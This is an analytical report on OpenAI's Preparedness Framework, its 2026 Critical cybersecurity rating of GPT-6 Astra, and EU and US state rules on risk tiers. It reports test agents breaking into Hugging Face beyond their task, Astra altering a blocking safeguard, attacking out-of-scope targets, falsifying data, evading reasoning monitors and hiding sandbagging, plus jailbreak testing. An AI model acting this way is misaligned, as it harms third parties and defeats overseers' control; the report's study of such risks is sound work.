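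At five times the 2024 pace, each month brings five months' worth of progress. The total before the indicator is met depends on what "several" means:

| Time at the faster pace | Equivalent progress at the 2024 pace | New generations, at four weeks each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 15 months | About 3 |
| 4 months | 20 months | About 4 |
| 6 months | 30 months | About 6 |

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, put the figure at about three years. It assumes that "several months" means six, and that the pace jumps to five times the 2024 rate and stays there. Those assumptions give two and a half years (6 × 5 = 30 months). Reaching three years would take just over seven months at that pace.

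The pace would probably rise gradually, though, which would add to the total. If it climbed steadily from the 2024 rate to five times that rate over two months, it would average three times the 2024 rate and bring another six months' worth of progress (2 × 3). Six months at full speed would bring 30 months' worth, for a total of 36. Three years is therefore a little high for the post's own assumptions but reasonable for a more realistic case. If "several" means three months, the total falls to 15 months plus the progress made during the build-up.

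Mowshowitz made much the same objection in 2025. He expected at least three generations of models, and probably at least four, to pass before the indicator was met, because each new model could help speed up work on the next. He called this far too late, but acknowledged that the lagging indicator was meant only as a backstop.

If the leading indicator works, OpenAI should halt before most of this progress happens. The framework also requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. But OpenAI gives no test for a superhuman research scientist, and thousands of agents, each somewhat worse than the best human researchers, might greatly speed up research without reaching that level. OpenAI would then have to rely on its forecasts or wait for the lagging indicator.

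Until then, a model that is High in self-improvement requires only security controls, which mostly protect against theft and intrusion. But such a model would very likely be High in cybersecurity too, in which case OpenAI would need protection against misalignment before using it on a large scale internally.

The LessWrong post also points out that Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's lagging indicator is a fivefold increase. The two companies measure progress differently, but the gap is large. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but would fall far short of OpenAI's.

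The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement or explaining how to compare releases. Two people could look at the same sequence of models and disagree about whether the pace had increased fivefold. OpenAI makes this judgment itself. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the system card of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, listed no outside evaluators.

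The post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon, a measure developed by METR, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This threshold would be clearer than "several months" of generational improvement, but it would still be difficult to measure because evaluators would need a good set of tasks that take experts about two months each.

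### Where alignment comes in

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Several abilities that matter for losing control of a model did not qualify, and OpenAI lists them as research categories, which have no thresholds. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

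Four of the five research categories are relevant to alignment, and OpenAI gives a potential response for each:

- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. If a model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI would require a report on its safeguards against misalignment.
- **Sandbagging** means performing differently in safety tests than in real use. OpenAI would find a way to test the model that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper bound on its abilities.
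- **Undermining safeguards** includes deceiving overseers or planting flaws in security code. For a High or Critical model, the case for its safeguards would have to hold up despite this behaviour.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** is the ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI would turn it into a tracked category.

Mowshowitz was alarmed by OpenAI's approach to models that undermine their safeguards. He argued that if a dangerous model is actively working against its safeguards, it is misaligned, and the developer should not be considering releasing it, however robust the safeguards seem. OpenAI's approach is easier to defend for research under tight restrictions than for a public release, but the framework does not distinguish between the two.

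When OpenAI does need to protect against a misaligned model, it can rely on one or more of five claims:

| Claim | An example of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| The model applies human values in new situations and shows very little sign of deception or scheming | Attempts to provoke harmful behaviour; no significant failures in past use |
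| The model follows instructions that rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or testing in realistic settings |
| People and other AI systems can detect and stop harmful actions | Tests with an agent trained to be adversarial |
| The model has no access to the tools or systems it would need | Attempts to break out of the restrictions |

Only the claims about values and instructions concern alignment. OpenAI must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one claim, but it could do so without either of these. For instance, it might show that monitoring would catch the harmful action and that the model lacks the necessary access.

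The evidence for alignment is also weaker than the evidence for oversight. OpenAI can test oversight by deliberately training an agent to misbehave and measuring how often monitors catch it. To show that a model has good values, OpenAI looks for bad behaviour and hopes to find little or none, but a model that hides its aims during testing could pass. If OpenAI judges the evidence this way, it has good reason to rely on monitoring and restrictions.

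OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment at the High threshold for only one of its three tracked categories, cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thought it strange that the requirement did not cover self-improvement. OpenAI would extend it to all three categories only for models it finds capable of long-range autonomy.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI says its approach "will need to be robust" to both malicious people and misaligned models. It does not explain how it will achieve this, and it never replaced the 2023 condition that a critical model must not start catastrophic tasks on its own initiative.

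### If a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer produces a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the reduction publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

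The clause rests on the same reasoning as Anthropic's 2024 footnote on careless competitors. Its weakness is that OpenAI can more easily argue that it adds no significant risk as a competitor makes the world more dangerous. Staying more protective than the competitor helps only if the competitor has meaningful protections. Because the clause covers Critical models, a competitor's conduct could also weaken the Critical standard once OpenAI has written it. OpenAI does not say whether it could use the clause to end a halt.

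Mowshowitz thought the clause could create good incentives if developers agreed on what counts as dangerous, partly because OpenAI would have to admit publicly what it was doing. But he worried that two companies might each call the other reckless. He suggested that OpenAI name the competitor and that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's model is no more capable and its protections clearly include all of the competitor's.

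In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the framework's provisions by how strongly each pushes the company to act, from allowing an action to demanding it. They found that OpenAI requests some evaluations and safeguards but demands none, and that the chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or act without them.

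Coggins and colleagues count a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it, so they would conclude that almost any voluntary policy guarantees nothing. Their finding about the chief executive is more specific to OpenAI. It matters most at Critical, where the chief executive would have to accept a costly halt but can also approve the standard that ends it.

### The four questions

1. **What is the highest defined level?** It is Critical, in all three tracked categories. OpenAI has defined no higher level in either version, and the threshold has no upper limit.

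2. **Are its safeguards specified?** No. OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified them. The 2025 text adds only that they must sufficiently minimize the risk during development and hold up against both malicious people and misaligned models.

3. **Does any level require evidence of alignment?** In 2023 OpenAI required it for critical models, in a narrow form. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI sometimes has to protect against misalignment, but it can do this by showing that a model lacks the ability or access to cause harm, or that oversight would stop it.

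4. **Has OpenAI stated when it would need no further level?** No. It calls the framework a "living document" and reviews it at least once a year. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had concluded that it needed something broader. It was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

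## GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated Critical

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had still not published its safeguards for that level. It announced the finding on 7 August, confirmed the rating on 1 September, and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

### The Hugging Face incident

The announcement followed a security failure in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but they went beyond the exercises. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

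OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Its research systems had less protection. OpenAI had mainly monitored the models its staff used and its main training runs, but not every test or training run in which a model could use tools. After the incident, it stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume.

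Earlier in July, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High in cybersecurity. In tests, Sol could find flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. After models that OpenAI had rated below Critical, its top threshold, broke into Hugging Face, some experts said that OpenAI's models had already passed that threshold. Whether they were right depends on how well defended Hugging Face's systems were and how new the method of attack was, since one of the two criteria for Critical requires a novel attack on a hardened target.

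### From the first warning to release

In early August, internal tests showed that Astra was much better than earlier models at coding and cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing Astra's development until OpenAI had the right safeguards.

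On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a larger interruption, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers used smaller experiments to check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

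OpenAI also described a new monitoring system for its research. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

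OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. It announced the rating on 1 September and, in the same post, judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

### How much development stopped

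The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not halt Astra's development in the ordinary sense of the word. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August, but other training and testing continued.

OpenAI could still argue that it complied. It had described the safeguards by the time it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, so on this reading the halt never had to begin. The framework also does not define "development", so OpenAI could also argue that it was free to continue any work that met the new controls. But if a developer can wait to confirm a rating until its safeguards are ready, the halt will never constrain it. OpenAI did tighten its controls as soon as it could not rule out the higher rating, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

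The two-week pause is not clear evidence that the framework worked, because the Hugging Face break-in may have done more to cause it than any capability threshold. In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident specifically, according to Fortune. In September, however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to make its training systems more secure.

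The longer hold on the largest run looks more like an if-then commitment, because OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. When it restarted the run, it reported that new safety and security requirements were in place, but not what it had learned about the model's alignment during the hold.

### The evidence for the rating

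OpenAI's stated conclusion follows the first of the two tests for Critical in cybersecurity, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

Part of the evidence was Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in a browser. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this score might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

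OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. On a separate test of analysing programs without their source code, Astra solved 99.2 percent of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The more direct evidence came from trials against real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. Security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the work, as a human researcher normally would. Astra broke through a widely used browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official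 release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two in detail, so the rating depended partly on judgment, and any error was probably on the side of caution.

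Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests of long, multi-step attacks. It completed nine of the ten tasks at least once, compared with six for Sol, and its average success rate was 59 percent, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. It also solved 20 of 22 shorter exercises, although it succeeded only about half the time in the evasion exercises. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

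### Protection against misuse

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking without being asked. Its best-known result on misuse comes from a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognize familiar prompts, OpenAI took half of them from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

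Refusing 91.5 percent of attacks would not be enough by itself, because a determined attacker can keep trying. But this test covered only the model. In its products, OpenAI adds classifiers that can block an answer while Astra is producing it, reviews suspicious accounts, and limits some cybersecurity work to vetted users.

Four private companies tried to defeat the combined protections, knowing more about them than ordinary users would. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. It expects some general-purpose jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

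### The evidence of alignment

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. In most of OpenAI's tests, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break rules or exceed its instructions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction in office work | 64% | 19% |
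| Attacked a decoy outside its assigned cybersecurity task | 56% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in simulated workplaces | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the decoy test after the Hugging Face incident. Researchers chose the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a second copy of the prize in nearby decoy systems outside the assignment, which gave a model that failed at the real task an incentive to cheat. Astra never attacked the decoys, and it solved the real task 1.3 percent of the time.

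OpenAI had penalized cheating in other tasks but had not trained Astra on similar decoys, so the result is some evidence that Astra applied what it had learned to a new situation. The evidence is limited because the test used only two kinds of decoy and OpenAI ran it under artificial conditions.

The coding tasks were more realistic. OpenAI took past work by its own employees and had each model produce the next step, with another AI system simulating the response. It counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, Astra changed a safeguard that was blocking a software release so that it could finish the job. However, Astra was flagged more often than its predecessor for searching for passwords and other credentials.

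The post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* bluntly objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from numbers gathered on mundane tasks. The objection is strongest for the risk that matters most at Critical, which is that a model behaves well in ordinary work because it has learned what its overseers want to see. Fewer flags still show that Astra causes fewer everyday problems.

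Outside testers also gave reasons for caution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

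Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI could not tell whether it would do the same to real targets. That is not very reassuring, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

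Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its warnings to say that the lack of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

### A model that is harder to monitor

If the evidence of alignment is weak, OpenAI has to rely more on noticing when the model misbehaves, which is also harder with Astra. OpenAI tested whether models could solve problems while following an instruction about how to write their reasoning. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. A model with this kind of control could keep its intentions out of the text that monitors read.

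Astra also relies less on written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimated that, without it, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For Sol, the figure was under four minutes.

In another experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly every case by GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

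This affects the framework itself because OpenAI bases its ratings largely on test results. Astra already had the highest possible rating in cybersecurity, but OpenAI rated it below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement after it scored under the thresholds for those levels. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had held back in those tests, but it did have evidence that it might not have noticed if Astra had.

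In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialized monitor that could see Astra's actions and reasoning still caught almost all the sabotage, although the system OpenAI used in practice sometimes failed to give sabotage its highest priority. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long, complicated reasoning inside ordinary text.

OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. This is close to a condition for stopping, but OpenAI did not specify the limit.

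### What OpenAI required at Critical

The closest thing to a published Critical standard is a short passage in OpenAI's September announcement. It calls for safeguards that robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened systems. Astra has to meet "a very high standard for alignment", and the safeguards have to quickly detect and contain any harmful action the model takes on its own.

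OpenAI did not publish a measure for deciding when it had met these goals. The system card lists the protections for Astra and three disasters they should prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. OpenAI's leaders based their decision on a fuller internal report, which the company withheld partly because it could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore see much of what OpenAI did for Astra, but not what it would require of a later model.

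OpenAI gave alignment a larger role for Astra than it had in the 2025 framework, which allowed the company to protect against a misaligned model through monitoring and restricted access alone. For Astra, OpenAI described alignment as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and wrote that there was "no substitute" for alignment in a large public release. It also began to require alignment tests before employees could use a new version of Astra, followed by a period of restricted use.

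OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for those tests, and its public argument relied heavily on Astra being better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Improvement on an earlier model is a weak standard when the new model can do far more damage, because the overall risk could be higher even if Astra misbehaves half as often.

The requirements also apply only to cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was beginning to prepare for a model that is Critical in biology. It was developing four scenarios to study and had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts. The public record shows no preparation this early for cybersecurity, but the biology work had not yet produced a standard.

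### GPT-6.2 and the promised rewrite

In August, OpenAI promised a revised Preparedness Framework, meant to cover training and deployment together and better reflect the capabilities of future models. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covered a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it still rated on the scale of High and Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

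OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra had been below that threshold eleven weeks earlier.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement rating. He did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough if they were ever needed.

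The new models were not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra. They scored similarly on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak at first, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some experiments it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

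Mowshowitz argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because he expects alignment to become harder and tests more misleading as models improve. That may be too pessimistic, since similar scores could also mean OpenAI's methods are keeping up. But OpenAI had said it would accept the decline in monitoring only up to a limit. It never published that limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

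The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections by stage. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. These protections resemble the broader approach OpenAI had promised in August. Because the stages follow a model's development rather than its abilities, they do not add a level above Critical.

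The Critical label became less informative as more models reached it, since it does not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from its successors. The jailbreak problems in GPT-6.2 also show that a new model can lose some of its predecessor's protections, so OpenAI could not rely on its approval of GPT-6 Astra for later models.

### The four questions

1. **What is the highest defined level?** It was still Critical in November 2026, after three OpenAI models had reached it.

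2. **Are its safeguards specified?** They are in part, and only for cybersecurity. OpenAI has published general goals and a description of what it did for Astra, but no measure that would show whether a later model's safeguards are good enough.

3. **Does any level require evidence of alignment?** OpenAI required it for Astra in practice, both before internal use and as the main argument for release. It did not publish a result that the model had to achieve.

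4. **Has OpenAI stated when it would need no further level?** No. It wrote in September that the models after Astra "will demand more of us", so it expects its safeguards to keep changing even if the name of the top level does not.

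## Highest tiers in the EU Code of Practice, US state law and other companies' frameworks

Governments have begun to regulate the safety frameworks that developers used to write however they chose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets how far a developer's scale of risk levels must extend, and laws in California and New York require large developers to publish their thresholds. None of these texts specifies a final level, and the EU rule would make it very hard for a developer to declare one.

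### The EU rule on unreached tiers

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

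The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls its levels "systemic risk tiers." A company that signs must define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, and may also cover its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. They must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model."

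Suppose a company has three tiers for cyberattacks and its best model is at the second. The company complies because none of its models has reached the third. If its next model does, the company has to define a fourth.

This rules out a final level in practice, since a company could call its top tier the last only until a model got there.

A company could satisfy the rule for years by defining one very distant tier. If tiers do not suit a particular risk, the company may use other criteria instead, unless the Code specifies that risk.

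The Code requires a company to describe the next capability and, for every tier, to outline the safeguards it would need. The company also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, though it can give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

Together, these duties resemble Anthropic's 2023 promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. Anthropic dropped that promise about three months before the Commission published the Code, which Anthropic later signed. Google DeepMind's old entry for models that could evade monitoring read only "Future work", which would probably not count as an outline of safeguards.

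### Acceptable risk under the Code

A signatory to the EU Code of Practice may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, or expects to soon, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going further. It may continue once it finds the risks acceptable in the new assessment, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimated the model.

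This is broader than most of the companies' own stopping rules because it covers development and can apply at any tier. But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies must at least set their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before a release.

The criteria do constrain companies, but companies can still revise their frameworks. They must explain each change in a changelog and send the unredacted new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so how much the criteria constrain them depends on how closely the AI Office checks the changes. The Commission's enforcement, which can include recalling models, was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

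Approvals under the Code are also temporary. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also reassess its whole framework at least every twelve months, looking a year ahead. A signatory can reuse some conclusions about one model for another that is "similarly safe or safer", but this option is for models that add no significant risk, so it would not let a signatory extend an approval to a much more capable successor.

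The Code addresses alignment indirectly. It requires companies to test their models' propensities as well as their capabilities, and to tell the AI Office how they intend each model to behave, including which principles it should follow and how it should rank them. An official could compare the test results with the intended behavior and judge whether the model is aligned. But the Code does not require the company to show that they match, and a company could argue that the risk is acceptable because its monitoring and restrictions are strong enough.

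### Thresholds in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

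The law does not set any of those thresholds. The company decides which capabilities would create a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

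Under California's law, a company could comply with a single threshold, because the thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" but do not have to. The law does not require the company to define another threshold after a model has passed the first. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

New York's law uses almost the same words about thresholds. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds, but still lets the developer choose them. The governor signed this version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

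The version that New York first adopted was stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban would have applied whatever the developer's own framework allowed, although it did not describe a level of capability either. Lawmakers removed the ban in the final version and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

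A later bill, the New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), would give the state a larger role. Introduced in May, it would have a state office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The bill was in committee in early June. Even if it passed, the annual reviews would make an official final level unlikely.

The state laws do give the companies' own promises more legal weight. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A clear promise to halt at a given level would carry a legal risk that a vague one would not. This could make developers keep their existing promises but discourage them from making new ones. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within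 30 days.

Neither law requires evidence that a model is aligned. Both require companies to describe how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. Both also require a report if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

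### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets these legal duties. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. It exists alongside the Preparedness Framework and, according to OpenAI, applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

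The new document covers less severe harms than the Preparedness Framework, because it uses much the same figures as SB 53. It also covers loss of control, which OpenAI defines as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Preparedness Framework put most of the relevant abilities into research categories without thresholds, but the new document gives them three tiers.

| Tier | General ability | Ability to evade oversight |
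| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below the level of human experts | Has basic awareness of its situation when prompted, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
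| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI's example of Tier 3 is a model that can gather resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it. The tier's definition is close to Google DeepMind's Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which Google had removed from its framework a month earlier. OpenAI's tier is harder to reach because it requires both stealth and superhuman ability. A model that could hide from every monitor but was only as good as a human expert would apparently remain at Tier 2.

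OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

The document sets no requirement specific to Tier 3. Under its general rule, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development and internal use. The document has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's automatic halt at Critical. A Tier 3 model might trigger that halt anyway. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical in self-improvement is whether the model is a superhuman research scientist, and a model better than the best experts at most complex projects could well be one.

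OpenAI would probably have to rely on alignment to show that the risk from a Tier 3 model was acceptable, though it does not draw this conclusion itself. Of the five claims it accepts in the Preparedness Framework, those about inability and oversight would be weak, because a Tier 3 model is by definition very capable and can evade monitoring. Denying the model access to the necessary tools might work for a while, but not reliably, because it can gather resources despite countermeasures. The remaining claims are that the model has good values or follows instructions. Evidence for these would be difficult to find, because even a Tier 2 model can evade many kinds of evaluation.

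OpenAI's cyber tiers show how the EU rule might work in practice. Its Tier 3 for cyberattacks has nearly the same wording as its Critical threshold. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so Astra appears to have reached the top cyber tier. The May document has no Tier 4, so under the Code OpenAI would need to define one. It may have defined one in the fuller version it must give the AI Office, but the public summary would not show it.

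There is a similar gap for harmful manipulation, a risk for which the Code requires tiers. OpenAI lists no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing a model beforehand. That is a reasonable view about influence campaigns, which depend heavily on how people use a model, but the Code does not allow it as a reason to have no tiers. OpenAI's document also doesn't estimate when models will reach the next tier.

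### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Magic

Other developers' frameworks mostly give less detail about what happens at the highest level. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Magic, which develops AI for coding. The table shows the highest level in each of these five frameworks and whether METR found conditions for halting development.

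| Developer | Highest level | Conditions for halting development | Risks related to AI research or loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Critical | Yes | None at the time; loss of control in version 2 |
| Microsoft | Critical | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Thresholds | No, only for halting deployment | Automated AI research |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds | No, only for halting deployment | Loss of control |
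| Magic | Illustrative thresholds for each risk | Yes | AI research and autonomous replication |

Microsoft and OpenAI use the label "critical" for different capabilities. Microsoft rates a model critical if it would make developing and delivering a known CBRN weapon much easier for a low-skilled person. OpenAI rates similar help with known biological threats only High, so a model could reach Microsoft's highest level but not OpenAI's.

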